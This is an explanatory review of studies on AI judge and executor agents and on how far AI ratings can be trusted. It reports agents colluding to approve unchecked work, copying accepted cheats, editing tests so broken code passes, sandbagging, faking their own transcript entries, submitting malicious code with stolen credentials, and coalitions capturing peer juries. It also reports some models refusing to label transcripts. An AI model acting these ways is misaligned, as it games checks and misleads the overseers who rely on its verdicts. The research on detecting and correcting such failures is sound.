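In all of these runs, the newcomer started without the old agent's history. A replacement that inherits the history may also inherit the behaviour. *Inherited Goal Drift* (2026) gave agents the goal of maximising profit for 30 steps, under pressure to pursue something else. Qwen3-235B and Gemini 2.5 Flash kept to the goal when they started fresh, but drifted when they inherited the history of GPT-4o-mini, which had already drifted. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5-mini mostly kept to the goal even then.

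### Which part of the memory matters

An operator might prefer to delete only the harmful part of an agent's memory, since the rest may be useful. Cahyono tried this after silently stopping the reward:

| Removed from both agents' memory | GPT-6-Luna | DeepSeek | Gemini |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Nothing | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Private notes | 66% | 100% | 90% |
| Reasons given for verdicts | 26% | 99% | 100% |
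| Messages between the agents | 0% | 100% | 45% |
| Everything | 0% | 0% | 0% |

Different models store the lesson in different places, and DeepSeek seems to store it in all of them. The private notes matter surprisingly little, given that Luo and colleagues found agents loosening the rule there just before they first accepted. Perhaps the notes help start the collusion, but once it is under way, the agents have repeated the same reasoning in their verdicts and messages, and any remaining copy is enough to sustain it.

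A small test with five GPT-6-Luna histories examined how far back agents must remember to keep colluding after the reward stops. Agents with their full history colluded in 72% of the first five episodes without the reward and 72% of the next five. Agents that could remember only the last five episodes colluded in 24% and then 0%, as the rewarded episodes dropped out of their memory. At least in this model, approving work without a reward was not enough to sustain collusion, and the agents had to remember when it had been rewarded.

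### When the agents can finally follow the rule

None of these changes made the rule easier to follow. Cahyono's most direct test of a change in the task did. He told the agents that the character limit no longer applied, so they could send complete logs, and made one agent's work faulty for three episodes. The other agent could find the fault by reading the log. Agents with a record of colluding accepted the faulty work in 0 of 45 cases with GPT-6-Luna, 0 of 45 with DeepSeek and 2 of 45 with Gemini. Agents with erased memories never accepted it.

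The result is impressive, but all the work in the test was faulty, so an agent that began rejecting everything would have scored just as well. Blanket rejection seems unlikely, because Luo and colleagues' untrained agents usually accepted once they had the complete log. A more practical concern is that the log may not arrive. Cahyono's settings list its delivery as scripted, whereas Luo and colleagues' agents had to send it themselves and often didn't, even when there was room for it. Their partners usually accepted anyway. Removing the character limit may therefore not be enough unless the system also ensures that the log is delivered.

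Cahyono also ran the opposite test, cutting each history off before the first episode in which both agents accepted, leaving mostly rejections. When the rule then changed to allow a verdict based on a summary, the agents accepted in 88 of their 90 first verdicts. The test is weakest for DeepSeek, whose shortened histories contained about two rejections on average, compared with more than five for GPT-6-Luna and eight for Gemini.

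The agents seem to carry over an interpretation of the rule, roughly that a summary is enough when the log can't be sent, rather than a habit of accepting or rejecting. Agents that had accepted before didn't accept the faulty work, and those that had rejected before didn't keep rejecting. The interpretation leads agents to accept work as long as the log can't be sent, even if the reward changes, and has no effect once the log is available.

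Cahyono draws a sharper contrast between agents with a record of obeying the rule, which follow a new rule at once, and agents with a record of relaxing it, which continue to do so after the reward ends. But the two tests aren't equivalent, because the new rule told the agents outright that a summary was acceptable, while the notice about the reward only repeated an instruction they had already learned to read loosely. The audit message is a fairer comparison because it directly contradicted what they had learned, and it changed GPT-6-Luna's behaviour a great deal.

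The lesson was also narrow. In a pilot with ten GPT-6-Luna histories, an auditor asked each agent whether it had received the complete log, and an honest "no" lost its partner 10 points. Colluding agents accepted in 50 of 60 verdicts and then told the auditor the truth all 60 times. In another version, one agent admitted that its answer might be wrong and asked its partner to accept the answer as a favour. The partner accepted only 2 of 27 wrong answers. Agents loyal to each other would probably have behaved differently.

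### Selected pairs and a second kind of task

The high rates apply only to pairs that started colluding within ten rewarded episodes, because Cahyono saved no others for the main results. Pairs that take longer to start may also stop more easily. DeepSeek and Gemini colluded in practically every episode when nothing changed, so a remedy could have weakened their tendency to collude somewhat without visibly lowering their rates.

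The results may also depend on the task. Cahyono repeated most of the experiments with GPT-6-Luna on questions that the agents answered by searching a database. Only five of eight pairs began colluding in time. When the reward stopped without notice, they still colluded in 12 of 25 episodes, compared with 11 of 20 while the reward ran. An agent paired with a newcomer still accepted half the time. But telling the agents that the reward had stopped almost ended the collusion (1 of 25 episodes), as did the audit message (1 of 20). On the code tasks, collusion had remained at 56% after the same notice.

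Five histories are too few to establish that the tasks differ, though the gap between 56% and 4% is large. These pairs learned to collude on database questions and then kept working on database questions. No pair switched between code and database work, so the study doesn't show whether agents that stop checking code would also stop checking database searches.

### One accepted cheat in a shared record

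*Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) moves agents to new problems. The agents are executors, and software checks their work instead of another agent. Each gets a programming problem with one wrong test, so a correct program always fails. The instructions forbid writing code to suit particular test inputs and tell the agent to report a task that can't be completed. But the software accepts any program that passes all the visible tests, so cheating is the only way to have a program accepted.

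In the team experiments, agents could open a record of the programs that their teammates had submitted, usually with the software's labels. Vaid ran 17 experiments with 20,111 agents, counting each working session as an agent. Most used GPT-5.6-Luna, and so do all the figures in this table:

| What the agents saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---:|
| No teammates at all | 7% |
| Only honest work in the record | 4% |
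| A teammate's accepted cheat | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a line saying an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A cheat that an AI reviewer had judged, nearly always rejecting it | 34% |

The rows come from several experiments that differ in other ways, so small differences between them mean little. Within one experiment, the audit line alone reduced cheating from 96% to 68%. The AI reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the cheats stayed in the record, where other agents could read them. A third of the agents that saw the cheat there still cheated.

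Agents seem to be influenced both by seeing a cheat that works and by a label indicating that it is allowed. They copied the same cheat much more often when it was labelled as accepted, but most also copied one that the software had labelled as rejected. Permission also had an effect when agents had no cheat to copy. When Vaid told single agents that the software accepts code that passes the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated without seeing anyone else's work, compared with 4 of 68 team agents who had an empty record and were not told this.

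Warnings worked best before the cheat had official approval. After an honest teammate sent a message naming the faulty test and the rule, the cheating rate was 20% if the cheat had no label and 82% if it was marked as accepted. In a larger team with one unlabelled cheat, 61 of 80 agents cheated when they received no warning, 12 after one warning and 2 after two.

Claude Opus 5.5, by contrast, saw an accepted cheat in 84 cases and reported the faulty test every time. Other Claude models may not do the same. Hu, Ghahremani and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Hacking as a Transmissible Strategy in Multi-Agent Coding Systems*, found that Claude Opus 4.7 copied teammates' cheats far more readily than GPT-5.5 did. They also found that cheating spread through shared memory and, on hard problems, continued after the original cheater had left.

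Vaid planted the first cheat in most experiments, so those experiments don't show how often one appears on its own. Constantin (2026), in *DeepMind's agents cheated. Then other agents told on them*, reports a case where one did. One of 100 Gemini agents working on mathematical conjectures discovered a flaw in the grading software, and the trick spread in 27 minutes. About a quarter of the agents reported it.

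### Taking the cheat to a new problem

Vaid gave agents a second problem to see whether the cheating would carry over. This problem also had a faulty test, but its record was empty. Among agents that had seen an accepted cheat on the first problem, 70% cheated on the second, compared with 32% of those that had started with an empty record. These agents continued in the same conversation, so they could still see everything from the first problem. When a new agent took over with only the first agent's notes, the rates were 39% and 32%, so most of the effect was gone.

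Cheating also did not carry over to a second problem in the largest experiment. Vaid connected agents in networks of 256, where each could see the code of six neighbours and one planted agent cheated in every round. On the first problem, 44% of agents with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. On the second, all 3,055 agents followed the rule. This result may differ from that of the two-problem experiment because the networks never marked a cheat as accepted, but the experiments also differed in other ways. A new problem from the same set, with the same kind of fault, is also a modest change.

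### Notes that travel further than they should

Vaid's agents lost most of the behaviour when only their notes were kept. *The Memory Trap* (Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues, 2026) found a much larger effect from notes, even though the agents had done nothing wrong when they wrote them. The agents spent ten sessions updating outdated tests for correct programs. In later sessions, the test was right and the program was broken, for instance because it gave an unknown user administrator rights. In 82% of cases, Claude Sonnet 5 with its own notes changed the test so that it no longer caught the fault. The rate was 3% with no memory and 1% with a complete transcript of the earlier sessions.

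The transcript still showed why updating the test had been right, which a note such as "when a test disagrees, update the test" leaves out. Vaid's agents may have written less general notes, though the models and tasks differed too. Transcripts weren't always safe either, since they raised the rate for Claude Sonnet 4.6 from 11% to 45%.

Harmless conversations can also change how an agent judges. Liang and colleagues had users talk about a painful event, such as losing a job, and ask for kindness instead of advice. Agents with notes from these conversations later reviewed mathematical solutions that they took to be the user's own. Claude Opus 4.7 missed the error in 22% of wrong solutions, up from 16% without the notes. Notes from users who had suffered from careless praise had a much stronger effect in the opposite direction, and the same model claimed to find flaws in 60% of sound arguments,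 up from about 1%. Nobody had rewarded either kind of error. A judge's error rates measured with an empty memory may therefore differ considerably from its rates after it has been working for a while.

### Where the two studies agree and differ

In both games, the feedback makes honesty look like failure. Cahyono's agents are told they were wrong when they reject correct work for lack of a log, and Vaid's see correct programs marked as rejected. In both, an approval keeps much of its influence after someone withdraws it. The behaviour weakens or disappears when an agent loses the record of what happened, but stopping the reward or reversing a label leaves that record in place.

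Cahyono's and Vaid's results differ on how easily one agent picks up the behaviour from another. Cahyono's newcomers never accepted without the log while the reward was off, although they were exchanging messages with a partner that usually did. Vaid's agents needed to see only one accepted cheat. The difference is probably due to what the agents could observe. With the feedback switched off, a newcomer had no direct way to find out that its partner was accepting without the log, or that doing so had once earned points. Vaid's agents could read the cheat and the software's approval next to it.

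Cahyono's agents also had an excuse for breaking the rule that Vaid's did not, because they could not approve good work without breaking it. They judged faulty work properly as soon as the log was available. Vaid's agents could report the faulty test from the start, but most of those that saw an accepted cheat did not. Making the rule possible to follow was the most reliable remedy in Cahyono's game, but it would not have helped in Vaid's, where the software needed to stop accepting programs that cheat.

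## What a high rating from one AI about another can be trusted for

The researchers in these experiments usually knew the right answer, so they could see when a judge had approved something it shouldn't have. People who use AI judges in their work mostly can't check for such mistakes this way. METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous behaviour, has openly acknowledged having this problem when it investigated the Hugging Face incident.

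### Three investigators and 1,300 transcripts

Many of the agents in that incident had tasks that happened to be unsolvable, and they looked for other ways to satisfy an automated grader. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) describes in detail how three investigators spent six days at OpenAI's offices reconstructing what the agents had done. They had about 1,300 transcripts, many of them millions of tokens long, and 1.2 million entries from the agents' message board. Semafor estimated that the transcripts alone were as long as roughly 10,000 novels.

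The investigators therefore left most of the reading to AI agents running on GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. About 5% of the agents under investigation ran on the same model.

The investigators' main method was a sweep for one kind of behaviour, such as deceiving humans. GPT-5.6 Sol went through every transcript in pieces, listed the entries that showed the behaviour, explained each one and rated its importance from 1 to 5. Another agent then read the highest-rated entries and a random sample of the rest, and wrote a report. The investigators ran twelve sweeps over the full set. This work produced well over a thousand pages of analysis, and people read only a small part of the transcripts, mostly passages the agents had picked out.

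### What the AI analysts got wrong

METR calls its analysts "often unreliable". One left a large amount of data out of an early chart, and nobody noticed for some time. Another invented differences between two sets of transcripts. A third searched for anything interesting and returned many claims that didn't hold up and some real examples of conflict between agents.

An early sweep for deception also missed that some agents had faked entries in their own transcripts. The investigators came across examples during follow-up work, then ran a sweep specifically for tampering and found at least 96 cases. Similarly, Mohammadi's judge caught every faulty step it was told to look for but few of the invented promises in the reply. An operator therefore needs to know exactly what an AI judge was looking for when it reports that it found nothing.

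The analysts also tended to adopt the point of view of the agents they were reading about. One agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code with a harmless-looking description, and the analyst's account didn't make clear that this was deceptive. A second analyst reviewed the case and suggested that the first might have overstated the concern, partly because other agents had approved the submission. The investigators saw no evidence that either analyst was lying, but they weren't confident that they would have noticed.

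METR thinks a reasonable person with the same instructions and enough time would have avoided most of these errors. But nobody had that much time, and METR says a similar investigation would have been completely infeasible without AI.

### How the investigators checked the analysts

Checking worked best when the investigators had something to compare the analysis with. The transcripts gave no times for individual actions, so the analysts estimated them from the moments when an agent happened to see a clock. To test this method, the investigators hid known times one at a time and compared each with an estimate made from its neighbours. Across about 139,000 comparisons, the median error was 12 seconds and 99.8% of estimates were within five minutes, though the worst was off by about nine hours. But the known times cluster together, so the test is weak evidence of how accurate the estimates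 are in stretches without any.

In another check, meant to show whether transcripts were missing, an analyst tried to trace 100 random messages from the board to the agents that wrote them. On the investigators' second visit, when they had only about 285 transcripts, the analyst traced 3 of the 15 messages about the attack. OpenAI then searched the same transcripts more thoroughly and traced 6. The analyst was right that most of the relevant transcripts were missing, but it had missed half of the messages that OpenAI could trace. On the third visit, the investigators had a larger set of transcripts and told the analyst to try other methods whenever a search failed. It traced 99 of 100 messages to an agent.

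These checks support the timeline and the completeness of the data, but they can't confirm a judgment such as how deceptive an agent was. To judge that, the investigators had to read passages themselves, and they found both the passages and the analysts' reports hard to interpret.

### Good for averages, weaker on single cases

In *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, Hall and Thompson (2026) followed up METR's doubts by testing AI auditors on older transcripts that people had already labelled. With the auditors set to wrongly flag 5% of innocent transcripts, the best ones caught nearly all the reward hacking and about 80% of the sandbagging, in which a model hides what it can do. Most of the sandbagging came from models that researchers had told to sabotage a task, so sandbagging that arises without such instructions could be harder or easier to spot. Claude Fable 5 and Opus 5 refused to label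 any of the transcripts.

Hall and Thompson conclude that AI auditors are very useful for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not for catching nearly every case. Suppose 100 of 10,000 runs involve sandbagging, and an auditor catches 80% of those but also flags 5% of the innocent runs. It flags 80 sandbagging runs and 495 innocent ones, so only 14% of its flags are right, and it misses 20 cases. But an operator who knows both error rates can calculate the true share of sandbagging, 1%, from the 5.75% of runs that were flagged.

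Even this estimate is sensitive to the false-alarm rate when misbehaviour is rare. If the true rate were 5.5%, the same flags would imply that only about 0.3% of runs involved sandbagging.

### The case for using AI judges anyway

Human judges make mistakes too, and they are slow and expensive. Zhuge and colleagues' agent judge needed two hours for checks that took three experts 86.5 hours. AI judges can also cover work that people would never get to. King and Worthington (2026) mention in *AI Article Reviews Dominate Human Peer Reviews at Their Best* that the AAAI-26 conference added one AI review to the human reviews of each of its 22,977 papers. They compared AI reviews of journal articles with reviews that were written by well-paid experts and that editors and authors considered unusually good. The AI reviews were better by every measure the two could construct.

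The best models also agree with experts about as well as experts agree with each other. In *InsightPro* (2026), three experts and several AI judges scored 72 research ideas written by AI. The experts' scores correlated with each other at 0.57, with GPT-6 Astra's at 0.59, and with those of the weakest judge, Qwen3.8-27B, at only 0.43. Astra fell short of the experts on one of the six criteria, the soundness of the idea, which is the one that matters most for judging whether work is correct.

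Consistency is harder to assess. *56.5% Score Drift* (Voss, 2026) reports a University of Auckland study in which models reviewed each conference paper ten times. The most consistent model, GPT-6 Sol, gave all ten reviews the same score for only 56.5% of papers. Ten identical scores is a demanding standard, and a judge that gave its usual score 94.5% of the time, independently on each attempt, would do about as well. Averaging several scores can remove most of this variation, but not the errors that the judge makes every time.

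### Eight reviewers that count as three

*Second Opinions or Echoes?* (Wei et al., 2026) compared reviews by up to eight AI models from different families with the original human reviews of 1,404 papers submitted to six machine-learning conferences. A single AI reviewer agreed with the human reviewers about as well as another human did, but all eight together scored papers only as well as 2.4 to 3.0 humans.

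The reason is that the AI reviewers tend to make the same mistakes. Their scoring errors were two to four times as correlated as those of the human reviewers. Suppose that all judges make errors of the same typical size, and that the errors of any two have a correlation of r. Averaging n of them is then as good as averaging

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent judges. With r = 0.3, eight judges count as 2.6 and a hundred count as 3.3. No panel can count as more than 1/r, however large it is. A ninth AI judge would add less than a tenth of an independent judge, while a person whose errors were unrelated to the panel's could add much more.

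Choosing models from different companies doesn't solve this, as Goel and colleagues' comparison suggested. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) found the same pattern among more than 350 models. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60% of the time.

Discussion doesn't help much either. When Wei and colleagues let the models read each other's reviews, the models' scores moved closer together but no closer to the human scores. They also had nine AI adjudicators decide which papers to accept. All nine contradicted the conference's decision on 11.2% of papers when they had AI reviews, and on 5.8% when they had human reviews. This comparison favours the human reviews, because the conferences had based their decisions on them.

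The eight AI reviewers also missed between 33% and 47% of the weaknesses that the human reviewers had raised, so a panel can leave out a great deal that people consider important. This doesn't show that AI reviewers find less overall, because they got no credit for weaknesses that only they had noticed, some of which were presumably real. Wei and colleagues tried six remedies, including more varied models and instructions not to conform. None both restored independent judgment and improved the panel's scores.

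### Finding what every judge missed

An operator who looks only at the work a panel selected can't tell what the whole panel overlooked. *Multi-Agent Screening* (2026) illustrates this with an invented conference where three AI reviewers nominate 200 of 1,000 papers and human experts accept 120 of those. The reviewers seem fairly reliable, but the other 800 papers could include any number of good ones.

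The overlap between reviewers can be used to estimate how many good papers all three missed. Among the accepted papers that the third reviewer did not nominate, the first reviewer alone nominated 30, the second alone nominated 30, and both nominated 6. The second reviewer therefore missed 30 of the first reviewer's papers and found 6, a ratio of five to one. If the two worked independently, the same ratio should hold for the papers that the first reviewer missed. The second reviewer found 30 of those, so all three would have missed about 150.

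AI reviewers probably tend to overlook the same papers, so 150 is a minimum for the number of good papers the panel missed. The panel has then found at most 120 of 270 good papers, or 44%. In the worst case, if all 800 remaining papers are good, it has found 13%.

A fourth reviewer of the same kind would add at most 30 good papers. If experts instead read a random 192 of the 800 rejected papers, they could expect to find at least 36 good ones and could estimate, without assuming anything about the reviewers, how many the panel had missed. Likewise, when the judges are looking for faults, the operator should have people examine a random sample of the work that no judge flagged.

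### When the judges form a coalition

Besides sharing mistakes, judges can work together against the system. When a cheat spread among the 100 Gemini agents that Constantin described, the agents that reported it couldn't stop it. Clark explains in *Import AI 472* that they had no way to remove a false proof and that nobody was monitoring the channel for their reports.

Google DeepMind's *AI Agents Can Self-Govern* (2026) tested what happens when agents can enforce the rules themselves. In the experiment, 100 agents worked on 71 mathematical conjectures written in Lean, a language that lets software check proofs. Without enforcement, 44 to 50% of the proofs were fraudulent. With it, the agents retracted every fraudulent proof and expelled every offender without punishing any honest agent, even though nobody had told them to monitor each other.

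This worked until a dishonest coalition made up about half of the agents. It could then take over the peer juries that decided punishments and use them to expel honest agents. A threshold near half makes sense if jurors are drawn at random from the agents. With 30% dishonest agents, a jury of five has a dishonest majority 16% of the time, and a jury of eleven 8% of the time. With 50%, the chance is one half for any odd number of jurors, so a larger jury no longer helps. Each expulsion of an honest agent then increases the coalition's share, which makes its next majority more likely.

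Independent juries and agents with a designated police role resisted takeover better. Formal proofs are also easier for any jury to judge, because a juror who suspects a trick can usually find out by examining the proof. A jury assessing research papers would have no such test, and even honest jurors could all miss the same flaw.

### Correcting the score with human labels

An operator who knows how often a judge wrongly approves and wrongly rejects can correct its overall approval rate, though not its individual verdicts. Jain and colleagues did this for the judges of student programs. Using a few models whose comments people had labelled, they estimated how often each judge approved valid and invalid comments, then used a regression to correct the scores of other models. After calibration on five labelled models, the largest error was 1.2 percentage points, less than half the largest error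 of the panel with four vetoes. A majority vote was off by up to 14.8 points. The result is promising, but people had labelled only six models in total.

The simplest correction, for a single judge, just reverses the formula for the approval rate. If a is the share of results that the judge approves, and q₁ and q₀ are again its chances of approving good work and rejecting bad work, then the share of good results is

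θ = (a − (1 − q₀)) / (q₁ + q₀ − 1).

Take a judge that approves 96% of good results and rejects 25% of bad ones, which is close to what Jain and colleagues found. Suppose it approves 90% of an executor's work:

θ = (0.90 − 0.75) / (0.96 + 0.25 − 1) = 0.15 / 0.21 ≈ 0.71.

So an approval rate of 90% means that about 71% of the work is good. This estimate is very sensitive to the approval rate and to the judge's error rates, because the judge approves good and bad work at similar rates. One more point of approval would raise the estimate by almost five points. If the judge actually rejects 20% of bad work instead of 25%, the estimate falls to 62.5%, and at 30% it rises to 77%. For a judge that was right 90% of the time on both good and bad work, one more point of approval would raise the estimate by only 1.25 points.

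The operator would need about 290 bad results with human labels to estimate q₀ within five points. If 29% of the work is bad, that means labelling around 1,000 results. Those 1,000 labels would already show the executor's accuracy to within three points without the judge. The correction therefore saves work only when the operator can reuse the same error rates for later work or other executors. However, the rates may not hold in those cases, because a judge may be more lenient towards a model similar to itself, and training an executor against the judge can change the rates completely.

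### What to find out before relying on a rating

An operator should know what evidence the judge had and whether the rating depends on it. *PaperAnchor* (2026) tested the second point by changing five numbers in each paper's text so that they contradicted the rest of the paper. More than nine in ten AI reviews quoted at least one wrong number, but the scores barely dropped. When the experiments and every table were removed, Claude Opus lowered its score by about 6 points out of 100, Sonnet by about 2.5, and Haiku not at all.

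The researchers take the quotes as evidence that the reviewers can detect errors, though a reviewer can also repeat a wrong number without detecting the mistake. Either way, the scores alone would mislead an editor. An operator can test any judge the same way by deleting the evidence from a few good results and checking whether the rating falls.

How far a high rating can be trusted also depends on what the judge gains from approving and what it has been told will follow from its verdict. Luo and colleagues' agents approved unchecked work because that earned them points, and some of Lynch and colleagues' judges gave false labels when they objected to how the labels would be used. The incentives of the people who oversee the judge matter too. METR accepts no payment from the companies it investigates, apart from free credits, but it acknowledges that wanting companies to keep inviting investigators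 influenced some drafting and editing decisions in its report.

The false-acceptance rate has to come from the same kind of task as the rating, because judges can err in opposite directions on different tasks. Jain and colleagues' judges approved most of the invalid comments on student programs. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (2026) cites a test by Mahmud in which twelve current models reviewed code for computer chips. All but one missed at most 3.5% of the faulty modules, but they rejected between 2% and 59% of the correct ones.

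A small human check can show whether an AI judge is too lenient or too strict. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers* (2026), a panel of AI judges decided whether reviews had found errors planted in scientific papers. One of the researchers made the same 132 decisions for one paper without seeing the panel's answers, and the two agreed on 96.2% of them. In all five disagreements, the panel credited a review with finding an error and the researcher did not. The panel therefore accepted 5 of the 91 claimed detections that the researcher rejected, a false-acceptance rate of about 5.5%, although with so few cases the true rate could plausibly be between 2% and 12%.

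A check like this needs to include enough bad work. If a judge rejects all 30 bad results it is shown, its false-acceptance rate could still be as high as 12%. Planting known faults in good work is an easy way to get more examples, as long as the planted faults resemble real ones.

Finally, the operator should find out what both agents remember. A test on fresh copies of Cahyono's colluding agents would have made them look much safer than they were. The executor's log is also a kind of memory for the judge. METR worried that reading hundreds of transcripts full of agents cooperating against the rules might make its own analysts more inclined to do the same. The operator can check for such an effect by giving some of the same cases to a fresh copy of the judge and comparing the verdicts.
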